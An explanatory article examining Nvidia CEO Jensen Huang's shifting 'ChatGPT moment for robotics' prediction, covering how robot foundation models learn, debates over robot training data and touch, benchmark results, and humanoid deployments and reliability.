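# The "ChatGPT moment for robotics": the prediction and its track record

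## What Jensen Huang said and what a "ChatGPT moment" would mean

The "ChatGPT moment for robotics" is a predicted breakthrough in robotics comparable to the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The best-known version comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most large AI models. The prediction concerns general-purpose robots, which can do many different tasks in places not set up for them. Most factory robots repeat one programmed job, such as welding the same seam on every car body, and an engineer has to reprogram them when the job changes.

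Some people in the industry think the prediction has already come true, and others expect nothing like it to happen. They disagree partly because they use the phrase for quite different events. Huang himself has variously said that the moment is coming soon, is happening now and has already happened.

### The statement of January 2025

On 6 January 2025, in a keynote at the Consumer Electronics Show (CES), a yearly trade fair in Las Vegas, Huang said, "The ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the corner", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO* (2025). In the next sentence, he said the technologies in the keynote would make "very rapid breakthroughs, surprising breakthroughs in general robotics" possible in "the next several years". This was the closest he came to giving a date, and it could mean 2026 or 2030.

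Nvidia launched two robotics products alongside the prediction. The first, Cosmos, is a family of what the company calls world foundation models, neural networks that take text, images or video and generate a virtual scene, including how it might develop. A developer can then train or test a robot in that scene. Nvidia (2025) released Cosmos under an open licence and listed 14 robotics and vehicle companies, along with Uber, among the first to adopt it. The second product was a set of tools for generating artificial motion data. Nvidia added it to Isaac GR00T, its programme for humanoids, which are robots with roughly the human body plan (some have wheels instead of legs). GR00T also includes models, simulation software and an on-board computer.

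Huang argued that humanoids would be worth having because they fit the world as it is. Robots on tracks or wheels need special surroundings, he argued, but three kinds of "robot" do not: software agents can use the computers already in offices, self-driving cars can use existing roads, and humanoids can work wherever people do. This argument concerns the size of the market, not the date, and Huang gave a separate reason why humanoids might come soon.

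The argument about timing concerned training data. People drive all the time, so recordings of driving are plentiful, but Huang called human demonstrations for humanoids "rather laborious". Nvidia's solution was to use AI and simulation software to turn hundreds or thousands of demonstrations into millions of synthetic ones. If synthetic motions teach a robot nearly as well as real ones, developers can make up for a shortage of human labour with more computing power, which Nvidia sells.

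### How a robot model turns images and words into movement

Demonstrations matter so much because of how current robots learn. Developers now try to control robots with robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and intended for many tasks, often after further training. A common type is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements.

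Suppose a robot is told to "put the glass in the sink". The software cuts each camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It also converts the words, and usually the current angles of the robot's joints, into lists of numbers. A single network takes in all these lists and links related ones, such as those for the word "glass" and the patches that show a glass. The network can do this before it has controlled a robot, because developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the web.

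The last step is to produce a movement, and models do this in different ways. Google DeepMind's RT-2, the 2023 model that brought the name "vision-language-action" into use, output movements as if they were words. It divided each quantity (the gripper's shift along three axes, its rotation about three axes and how far it opens) into 256 steps and produced a whole number for each. Many later models, including Nvidia's GR00T N1, add a second network that starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a short run of smooth joint commands. In both designs, the robot carries out the commands, takes new pictures and repeats the process, several times a second or faster. If the glass slips, the robot can adjust its next commands because the new pictures show the slip.

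The model is a policy, written π(a | o, l), which gives the probability of a movement a given an observation o (the images and joint angles) and an instruction l. Training adjusts the network until π gives a high probability to whatever a human demonstrator did in the same situation, so nobody writes a rule for glasses or sinks. The demonstrator often controls the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation, using a headset or a pair of hand controllers, for example. Collecting an hour of this data takes at least an hour of a person's time and usually occupies a robot as well, whereas the text that trained chatbots was already on the internet.

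### How the wording changed

Nvidia announced the humanoid programme, Project GR00T, at its GTC developer conference in March 2024, ten months before the CES speech. Nvidia (2024) described it as a foundation model that would let humanoids understand natural language and copy movements by watching people. Huang said in the press release that the enabling technologies were coming together for "giant leaps towards artificial general robotics". The company's recap of the keynote, *GTC Wrap-Up* (2024), contains no comparison with ChatGPT, though a recap leaves out most of a long speech.

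At CES in January 2026, Nvidia's press release quoted Huang as saying that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here". On stage, he said that the moment for physical AI was "nearly here", and added that "the physical world is diverse and unpredictable". Fortune noted the discrepancy at the time. The two statements also had different subjects. "Physical AI" is Nvidia's name for AI that acts in the physical world, and it includes self-driving cars, for which the company launched a family of open models, Alpamayo, at the same show. A breakthrough in driving would help make the stage statement true, but not the 2025 prediction about general robotics.

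By July 2026 Huang was saying that the ChatGPT moment for robots had happened a few years earlier. He was speaking to Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, in an interview in front of an audience of founders. Bu Shuqing (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, and Summify's *Jensen Huang*, a machine-made English summary, agree on this and on the event he meant, which was Nvidia generating a video of moving fingers and of a hand picking up a glass. Huang reasoned that if a model could generate that video, a model ought to be able to make a robot do the same thing.

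The comparison to ChatGPT has a technical basis. Two months earlier, in a conversation whose transcript the Milken Institute (2026) published, Huang had attributed ChatGPT's importance to "the ability to generate". A video is a sequence of images and a robot's motion is a sequence of joint positions, so a network that can learn to generate one may be able to learn to generate the other. But a robot's hand, unlike a hand in a video, has to exert force, pressing hard enough to hold a glass and gently enough not to break it. According to Summify's account of the interview, Huang acknowledged this, saying that the next step is for robots to respect causality, friction and tension, which is the purpose of Nvidia's world models and simulators.

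So the July statement is about a proof of principle. Its counterpart in the history of language models would be GPT-3 in 2020, or something earlier, when specialists could see what was coming but hardly anyone else had noticed, before ChatGPT. "Nearly here" in January and "a few years ago" in July cannot both describe the same event, and Huang has never said which event he means by a "ChatGPT moment".

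### ChatGPT as the standard of comparison

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free web page with a text box. Its model, from the GPT-3.5 series, descended from GPT-3, which software developers had been able to use for more than two years. OpenAI had trained the new version to hold a conversation and follow instructions, and it took no skill to use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Discussing Nvidia's claim in 2026, Fortune wrote that models of this kind "had existed for several years" and attributed the moment to the experience of using one.

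ChatGPT was therefore capable, widely used and famous within about two months. Robots could reach those three milestones years apart, so it helps to consider three versions of the prediction, one for each milestone.

On the capability reading, the moment comes when one model does most new tasks on request. The tasks have to be new, so a robot that folds shirts well after months of training on shirts does not meet this standard. Chatbots usually give usable answers to requests that no one prepared them for. Language models can also do an unfamiliar task after seeing an example or two in the prompt, with no retraining, which is called in-context learning. An equivalent robot would be told or shown what somebody wanted in a kitchen it had never been in, and would complete the job in a large share of attempts.

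On the product reading, the moment comes when many people or firms use such robots. Price, safety and repairs then matter as much as the model. A website can reach a hundred million users by adding servers, but every robot has to be built and delivered. Even with a perfect model, robots could not spread as fast as ChatGPT did in its first two months, so anyone who takes the product reading has to accept slower adoption or give up the comparison.

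The attention reading requires only that the public notice robotics. It is the easiest reading to satisfy, since a clip of a dancing humanoid may be enough. Fox Business explained Huang's phrase this way in 2025, as a reference to ChatGPT "spurring broader interest in generative AI technology".

Huang's words at CES in 2025 fit the capability reading best, because he spoke of breakthroughs in general robotics. Jim Fan, who leads a robotics research group at Nvidia, gave a more exact version of that reading in a 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, *Jim Fan on Nvidia's Embodied AI Lab*. He expected the next few years to make possible a single "foundation agent" that generalises across skills, robot bodies, and physical and virtual worlds. A laboratory could test that claim, unlike Huang's "around the corner".

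Abhinav Gupta, a co-founder of Skild AI, is closer to the product reading. Skild, a Pittsburgh company, makes control software for other firms' robots, and hundreds of factory machines already run it. In Tutova (2026), *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, Gupta argues that the moment is real but will arrive one deployment at a time, and that it has not yet reached the home. A moment that arrives this way is hard to distinguish from ordinary sales growth. Xavier Chi of the robotics startup Mbodi also expects gradual progress, but concluded from it on TechCrunch's podcast *Build Mode* in September 2026 that there will be no ChatGPT moment at all. Gupta and Chi may disagree more about what counts as a ChatGPT moment than about robots.

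### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia sells chips, simulators and models to companies that build robots, but does not build robots itself. Rev Lebaredian, its vice president for simulation technology, described this strategy to Fortune as supplying the picks and shovels. Nvidia therefore makes money when other companies try to build general-purpose robots, whether or not the robots work.

Nvidia also needs to show investors a new source of growth. When Huang presented GR00T in 2024, Meyer interpreted the push as an effort to persuade Wall Street that the company's growth would last (*Nvidia pushes hard into robotics and automotive*, 2024). By the time of the 2025 prediction, Nvidia's share price had risen nearly elevenfold in two years on demand for AI chips (Goldman, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang debuts new AI platform*, 2025).

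Physical AI is still a small part of Nvidia's business. Parekh (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts it at about $10 billion a year out of roughly $303 billion, or about 3 per cent, including cars and drones as well as robots. In the July interview, Huang called it "our next $100 billion business" (quoted in The AI Corner's *Jensen Huang Bet Wrong, Told the Truth*) and expected it to become one of the world's largest industries in more than three years but fewer than ten. He was forecasting revenue, with self-driving cars as the first big market, and his timeline was more definite than any he has given for the ChatGPT moment.

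Nvidia has also invested in some of its customers. It took part in the January 2026 funding round that valued Skild at more than $14 billion, so Gupta's agreement with Huang is not independent support. Huang has a good view of the field because so many robotics companies build on Nvidia's tools. That is a reason to take his prediction seriously, but a weaker reason to trust his timing, which has changed from one occasion to the next.

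### Why forecasters of transformative AI follow the question

Forecasters of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, are also interested in the prediction, though they have no stake in selling robots. They want to know how soon the automation of physical work would follow that of office work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought set out the reasoning in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Once AI can do most thinking work, the scarce input is people to build chip factories, lay cables and run laboratory equipment. AI could make those people more productive by directing them, but their number would still limit growth. Capable robots would remove that limit because they can build more robots and the factories that make them, so output could double repeatedly without a larger human workforce. A long delay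 between the two kinds of automation would keep human workers in demand, give governments time to adjust, and leave AI systems dependent on people for their power supply and repairs. For this argument, the capability reading matters first and the product reading soon after, because even a robot that can do any job would change little until millions had been built.

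## Can robots learn from data as chatbots did? The arguments and the laboratory tests

Because demonstrations are slow to collect, Huang's prediction, read as a claim about what robots can do, depends on how much robot data a general model needs and whether that data contains what a robot has to learn. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that there is far too little data. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that most of it is the wrong kind. Results from 2026 have weakened both arguments, though several of these results come from companies testing their own models.

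### The 100,000-year data gap

In the Science Robotics editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset at the time held about one year of data, and companies had needed most of a year to collect it. At that pace, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

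Goldberg gave his reading speed as 238 words a minute in The Investor's Podcast's *THE REAL ROBOTICS TIMELINE W/ KEN GOLDBERG* (2025). Rounded to 240, that is 126 million words a year of nonstop reading, or 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years (877 million hours). This is a realistic size for a training set. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion English words. In his editorial, Goldberg includes both text and images in the 100,000-year figure, but in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) he describes it as text alone, which fits the arithmetic better.

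Generalist, an American startup, has since trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of real-world data, according to Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI*. That is about 57 years, which cuts the ratio from 100,000 to roughly 1,750. However, Goldberg counted hours in which people operated robots, while Generalist's data, according to Trendflows' *The 99% Line*, comes from people doing tasks with gripper devices on their own hands. Open collections of actual robot data are much smaller. Open X-Embodiment, which 21 institutions assembled in 2023, holds about 2,000 hours, according to Davison, in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, and the newer ABC-130K holds about 3,600, according to *ZERITH V2.5* (2026).

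How long the rest would take depends almost entirely on whether collection speeds up. Trendflows puts Generalist's data at 270,000 hours in November 2025, so the company added some 230,000 hours in five months. At that pace, it would reach 877 million hours in about 1,600 years. If the total kept doubling every five or six months, it would get there in about five years, but the last doubling alone would take nearly half a million people working full time. Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years holds only if nobody ever collects data faster than in 2025, and he said on the podcast that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point". He expects general-purpose robots eventually, but says they will not come within two, five or even ten years.

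### Ways to close the gap

A robot model can learn some of what it needs from web text and images. This earlier training lets it recognise a teapot and connect it with water before anyone demonstrates pouring, so the demonstrations have to teach only the movements. This is a strong objection to the 100,000-year figure, because much of what a chatbot learns from its trillions of words (history, law, French) is of no use for loading a dishwasher. Goldberg answers that the movements are the hard part.

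Videos show how people move, and by Goldberg's count YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. But the picture is flat, so software can recover the path of each finger in three dimensions only roughly. Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that human data "is not a silver bullet" and that fine control will still take a lot of robot data. Generalist's gripper devices are a compromise because they record motion directly without a robot.

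Simulation can produce as many hours of training data as a developer can pay to compute. Goldberg accepts that it works for walking, flying and backflips, and for picking objects out of a bin, which his own group taught a robot to do using 6 million computer-generated grasps. It works badly when the robot's fingers and the object bend each other, as with a shoelace. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and no simulator models friction and deformation that precisely.

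Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. If 10,000 robots worked 20 hours a day, they would record 73 million hours a year and close the whole gap in 12 years. But customers will not buy 10,000 general-purpose robots until the robots are useful, and the robots need the data to become useful. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering wherever learning is not yet reliable. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years this way. However, its robots sort packages, so the data contain little about other tasks.

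Chris Paxton, a roboticist and blogger, combined several of these sources in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. He set a target of 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for Meta's older Llama 2. He assumed that a robot records ten frames a second, that each frame is worth one token and that only about a tenth of the time yields useful data. Collecting that much would take about 70,000 robot-years, rounded up, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots. Paxton divided the fleet's time by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, and arrived at 0.7 years and a cost of about a billion dollars.

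The last step overcounts the data. If every robot-year comes with ten years of simulation and ten of video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100, and the project would still take only a little over three years. Paxton himself raises a more serious doubt about whether a simulated hour can replace a real one at all if the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object.

### Whether hours are a fair unit

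The comparison equates an hour of reading with an hour of robot work, without good reason. Measured in bytes, the gap disappears. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) estimates that one robot with seven video streams records about 38 megabytes a second after compression. Goldberg's 12.6 trillion words, at six characters each, come to about 76 terabytes, which that robot would record in 23 days. Nobody expects 23 days of data from one robot to be enough, because each frame is almost the same as the one before.

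A model needs varied data, and neither hours nor bytes measure variety. Goldberg has used this point to argue that the real gap may be even larger. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that English speakers typically use about 20,000 words and put them in a line, while there are vastly more possible motions in space than possible sentences. Robot data is also harder to share. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) note in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that the same commanded displacement can produce different physical behaviour on different robots, so engineers still have to adapt a shared model to each new body.

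However, the number of hours a robot needs also depends on the training method. In a test by Skild AI (described below), two models learned from the same 100,000 hours, and one did seven times as well as the other on unfamiliar tasks. The data gap is best understood as an argument that robot data is scarce and expensive, which hardly anyone disputes, and it can't be used to predict when robotics will have its "ChatGPT moment".

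### Brooks's argument that dexterity needs touch

More data would not help if the recordings left out something essential. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argues that they leave out touch. He criticizes companies such as Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids largely on video of people using their hands.

Brooks points out that the supposed successes of learning from raw data, which are speech recognition, image labelling and language models, all relied on engineers who first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone research into what a listener needs to hear. Image systems arrange pixels in a grid and look for the same pattern everywhere in it, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models work on tokens, which build on the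 invention of writing. In each case people already knew how to record the signal, store it and play it back to another person. They have no such technology for touch, which the human hand senses with about 17,000 receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops a match, cannot pick it up from the table, and takes four times as long. This is one person and one task, and she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. It shows that fingertip touch makes people much faster and surer, but not that the task is impossible without it, since she did light the match.

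The best reply came from a test that Brooks had recommended as a measure of how far robots had to go. It was the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of 15 household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had just published. Holson thought the tasks would require more than cameras and simple grippers. Within months, a robot from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter, Holson told Scientific American for *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The company's robots have no force sensors. The model apparently infers force from wrist-camera images of the knife bending and the bread giving way. Holson, who had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, said he had "wildly underestimated" such robots.

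Goldberg, who agrees with Brooks on most things, has a similar example. For years surgeons removed appendixes and sewed up wounds with remote-controlled instruments that gave no sense of touch, judging the forces by watching the tissue. So cameras may be enough when they can see the contact, provided the software can interpret the picture as well as a surgeon does. A robot feeling for keys in a pocket can't see the contact, and Holson says nobody yet knows how it would manage. Brooks's argument still holds for that kind of work, and perhaps for fast work, but it now looks too strong as a general claim about what robots can learn from video.

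The Olympics are weaker evidence about general-purpose robots. The model trains on recordings of a person teleoperating a robot through each task hundreds of times, so the 11 tasks were not new to the robot. Holson also warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make it fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. In 2025, Physical Intelligence had separately tested an earlier model, π0.5, in homes that were not in the training data, where the robot did familiar kinds of chores, such as putting dishes in a sink. To meet the capability standard, a robot would have to handle an unfamiliar chore in an unfamiliar home.

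### Learning a task from one demonstration

In August 2026 two companies reported in-context learning in robots, which could attempt a task after a single demonstration.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot that attempts a task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. A person performs the task with handheld grippers, and the recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average. When Generalist instead gave the model ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83 per cent. For comparison, the company cites ChatGPT's forerunner GPT-3, which scored about 45 per cent on language tasks after one example.

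Generalist did not choose tasks that were absent from its training data, which covers about 1.9 million scenes from homes, factories and other places. The company describes the process as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The result therefore shows that a robot can infer what somebody wants from one example, which is useful, but not that it can do something wholly unfamiliar. Generalist does not say how many attempts it made at each task.

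Skild AI's *Introducing S1* reports results for familiar and new tasks separately. The company trained two kinds of model on the same data, in amounts from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. One kind received its task as a verbal instruction, the other as a video of somebody doing it. On familiar tasks, after 1,000 hours of training, the word-prompted model scored 53 per cent and the video-prompted model 43. On tasks absent from the training data, after 100,000 hours, the video-prompted model scored 66 per cent and the word-prompted model 9. The word-prompted model needed extra training on about 380 demonstrations of the new task to match the video-prompted model, which had seen one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, it scored 86 per cent.

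Skild also showed S1 potting a plant, making pour-over coffee and cooking pancakes, tasks of up to ten minutes that it had never trained on. In the plant task, the robot first moved 11 minutes after the recording started.

The 66 per cent is the share of steps that succeeded, not of whole tasks. When the robot failed a step, a person fixed the problem so that the robot could attempt the next one. If a task had ten steps and each succeeded independently 66 per cent of the time, the robot would finish the whole task without help in fewer than 2 attempts out of 100. The true figure could be much higher, because real steps are not independent or equally hard, but Skild reports neither that figure nor the number of attempts. The comparison between the two models is more convincing than the absolute score, since both had the same help.

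Skild has less evidence on new surroundings. It tested one familiar task by moving the objects up to 30 centimetres, replacing them with others that serve the same purpose, and finally arranging them so that the robot had to do half its actions with the other arm. In the last test, the word-prompted model lost up to three times as much performance as the video-prompted one. These checks are useful, but a stranger's kitchen would also have different counters, lighting and clutter.

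### Language models in control of robots

The results that most challenge the data-gap argument come from general-purpose language models. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm in September 2026 and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with impressive results after five tries. More systematic tests followed.

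XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a benchmark called Ember-0 on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of attempts. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2 per cent, according to QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). With 480 attempts per model, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before. Other models had failed at the T-shirt task 143 times. If a model can learn this mostly from text, images and code, robots need much less data of their own than Goldberg supposed. How much less depends on how much robot data OpenAI used in training. The Ember-0 robots stay at fixed workstations, so the scores don't measure how well the models work in new places.

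Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) varied the surroundings, but in simulation. The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. This measures how well a model performs a practised task in new surroundings, but not whether it can do a task without practice. Simulators are also least realistic where fingers touch objects.

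Language models are also slow, which matters more for a robot than for a chatbot. *Roboclock* (2026) measured the effect of this delay with 60 timed tasks, each run ten times at three levels of difficulty. Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 18.2 per cent of the easy runs when the clock stopped while it was processing, and in 8.2 per cent when the clock kept running. On the hard level, its success rate fell from 11.3 to 1.5 per cent. Faster chips would help, but even a short delay is too long for a robot that has to catch a slipping glass.

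Specialised robot models are still better at some kinds of movement. In RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, four leading language models beat the specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, according to Xinzhiyuan's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it could not lift it until the testers told it to hold the handles. An obvious remedy is to let a language model and a robot model share control. Researchers who paired GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 reached 48 per cent on part of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026).

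All these scores may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in its overall ranking. Playground sells evaluations to robot developers, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent, but it also reports that most tasks in tests with real robots remain unsolved.

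## What deployed robots and investment show

Humanoid makers now ship tens of thousands of robots a year, and a few of those robots work on production lines. These shipments show that factories can build humanoids in quantity. They are weaker evidence that the robots are useful, because many buyers want them for research, data collection or display.

### How many humanoids companies sell, and for what

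The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, published its first count of humanoids in September 2026. About 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said many of these had gone to research institutions, or to companies that used them to generate training data, and were not doing productive work. Carmakers, among the main early customers, were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots in their plants. Factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is about 86 for every humanoid sold.

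The 7,000 figure counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres, according to the IFR press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Unitree alone shipped 5,500 humanoids of all sizes that year, according to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026), but its popular G1 model is about 130 centimetres tall, which is below the IFR's cutoff.

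Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives research firms' counts of 19,100 (Smart Analytics Global) and more than 22,000 (Counterpoint). A third firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. All agree that sales are rising fast and that Chinese companies make most of the robots. If shipments in the second half only match IDC's figure for the first, the world will gain one humanoid in 2026 for every 13 new industrial robots.

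More than 300 robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, perform and guide visitors at a theme park in Hengqin, in southern China, and another 100 work as shopping guides in Asda supermarkets. Gasgoo reports that AgiBot also has a wheeled model on a tablet inspection line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, where it tests screens, sound and radio emissions at the factory's pace. A theme park greeter can be worth its price without handling anything, so shipments on this scale satisfy the attention reading of Huang's prediction better than the product reading.

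### Robots on production lines and in homes

The most prominent factory trial of 2026 took place at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the Texan company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order they were needed on the production line. Google DeepMind supplied two models, one to keep track of the whole job and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, to move the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026).

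The robot worked on a real production line without a remote operator. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved the model markedly and that performance fell only slightly on the real line, Song Ziqiao (2026) reported for the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily. But DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran, according to Ifeng's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

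During 2025, robots made by Figure, a Californian humanoid company, lifted sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a welding fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure says they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, and that the target was to place more than 99 per cent correctly in each shift with no human intervention. BMW has since expanded its humanoid tests at Spartanburg and in Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026).

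Spirit AI, a Beijing startup, has tens of wheeled humanoids on production lines at the battery maker CATL and the retailer JD.com. CATL said in December 2025 that the robots plugged in battery connectors correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026) reports that Spirit AI's robots succeed at simple tasks in tidy living rooms 90 per cent of the time. The company's chief scientist, Gao Yang, said that the robots still had difficulty unscrewing a bottle cap and doing tasks they had not seen before. The connector job is much closer to conventional automation than household work is, since the robot repeats one operation at one workstation.

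Homes are harder for robots, and people still do some of the robots' work there. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for Neo, a $20,000 home humanoid, and offered to have an employee operate it remotely for chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried Neo before the launch, a person operated it throughout, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The IFR says that most uses of humanoids are specialised and often need teleoperation.

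A deployment can be genuine even if it uses teleoperation. An operator can take over when a robot gets stuck, and the recording then becomes training data. But few companies report how often people step in, which makes their success rates hard to interpret.

### What 96 per cent means at work

A robot that makes n picks an hour, each with probability p of success, fails n(1 − p) times an hour on average. At 60 picks an hour, slightly fewer than the number of parts Figure's robots loaded at BMW, a 96 per cent success rate means 2.4 failures an hour. A 99.9 per cent success rate means 0.06 failures an hour, or one about every 17 hours.

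Whether 2.4 failures an hour is acceptable depends on how much disruption each one causes. If a worker can fix each failure in two minutes, a robot with a 96 per cent success rate needs about five minutes of help an hour, and one person could in theory look after 12 of them. At 99.9 per cent, one person could look after 500. But if a dropped bracket stops the whole line, even a few failures a day may cost more than the robot saves.

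The example uses DeepMind's 96 per cent as the success rate per pick, which may understate the robot's reliability. If one attempt meant filling a container with ten brackets, the success rate per bracket would be about 99.6 per cent.

The last few percentage points of reliability take so long because failures become rare and their causes varied. Engineers can collect 100 failures in 42 hours from one robot that succeeds 96 per cent of the time, but need almost 1,700 hours, or ten weeks of nonstop work, if it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. A hundred of the more reliable robots would produce the same number of failures in 17 hours, but few customers will take a hundred robots before they are reliable.

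Companies that rent robots instead of buying them leave more of the risk with the maker. The logistics company GXO plans to rent up to 1,000 Apollo robots for its warehouses over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The plan depends on successful trials, so 1,000 is a maximum, not a firm order.

### Brooks's ten-year rule

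Rodney Brooks has turned this experience into a rule. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* (2024), he wrote that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9 per cent of the time. After that, "Every 10 more years gets another 9 in reliability." Vision-language-action models date from 2023, so by this rule they would not be ready for routine use before 2033.

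Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* describes a longer process, of which the rule covers one part. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype spreads much faster. A well-engineered product usually takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption if it is software, and longer if it is hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use. Brooks thinks bad predictions come from confusing these time scales, for example by treating a burst of laboratory results as a sign that mass adoption is near.

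His main example is the self-driving car. He heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo robotaxis. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which he calls tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

Skild AI, with its software in hundreds of factory robots, seems to break the rule. The company is three years old and took in about $30 million in under six months of 2025, according to Tutova. But that figure is revenue, not profit, and Skild has not shown that its robots work 99.9 per cent of the time. Whether it breaks the rule also depends on the starting date. In 2015 Abhinav Gupta, later a co-founder of Skild, and Lerrel Pinto had a robot at Carnegie Mellon University teach itself to grasp objects in 50,000 attempts. Skild reached substantial sales ten years after that experiment,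 as Brooks would expect, but two years after the first vision-language-action model.

This flexibility makes the rule hard to refute. ChatGPT spread in far less than 20 years, but Brooks can answer that the research behind it goes back to a 1943 model of the neuron. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening the cycles, he replied that people had believed the same about every technology he listed. His reply is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the delay is fixed. A large fleet can expose rare failures in days, and a software update can correct them in every robot at once. The rule works best as a default for robots that have to be cheap and very reliable, and it has little bearing on jobs where 96 per cent reliability is good enough.

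### Nvidia's own assessment

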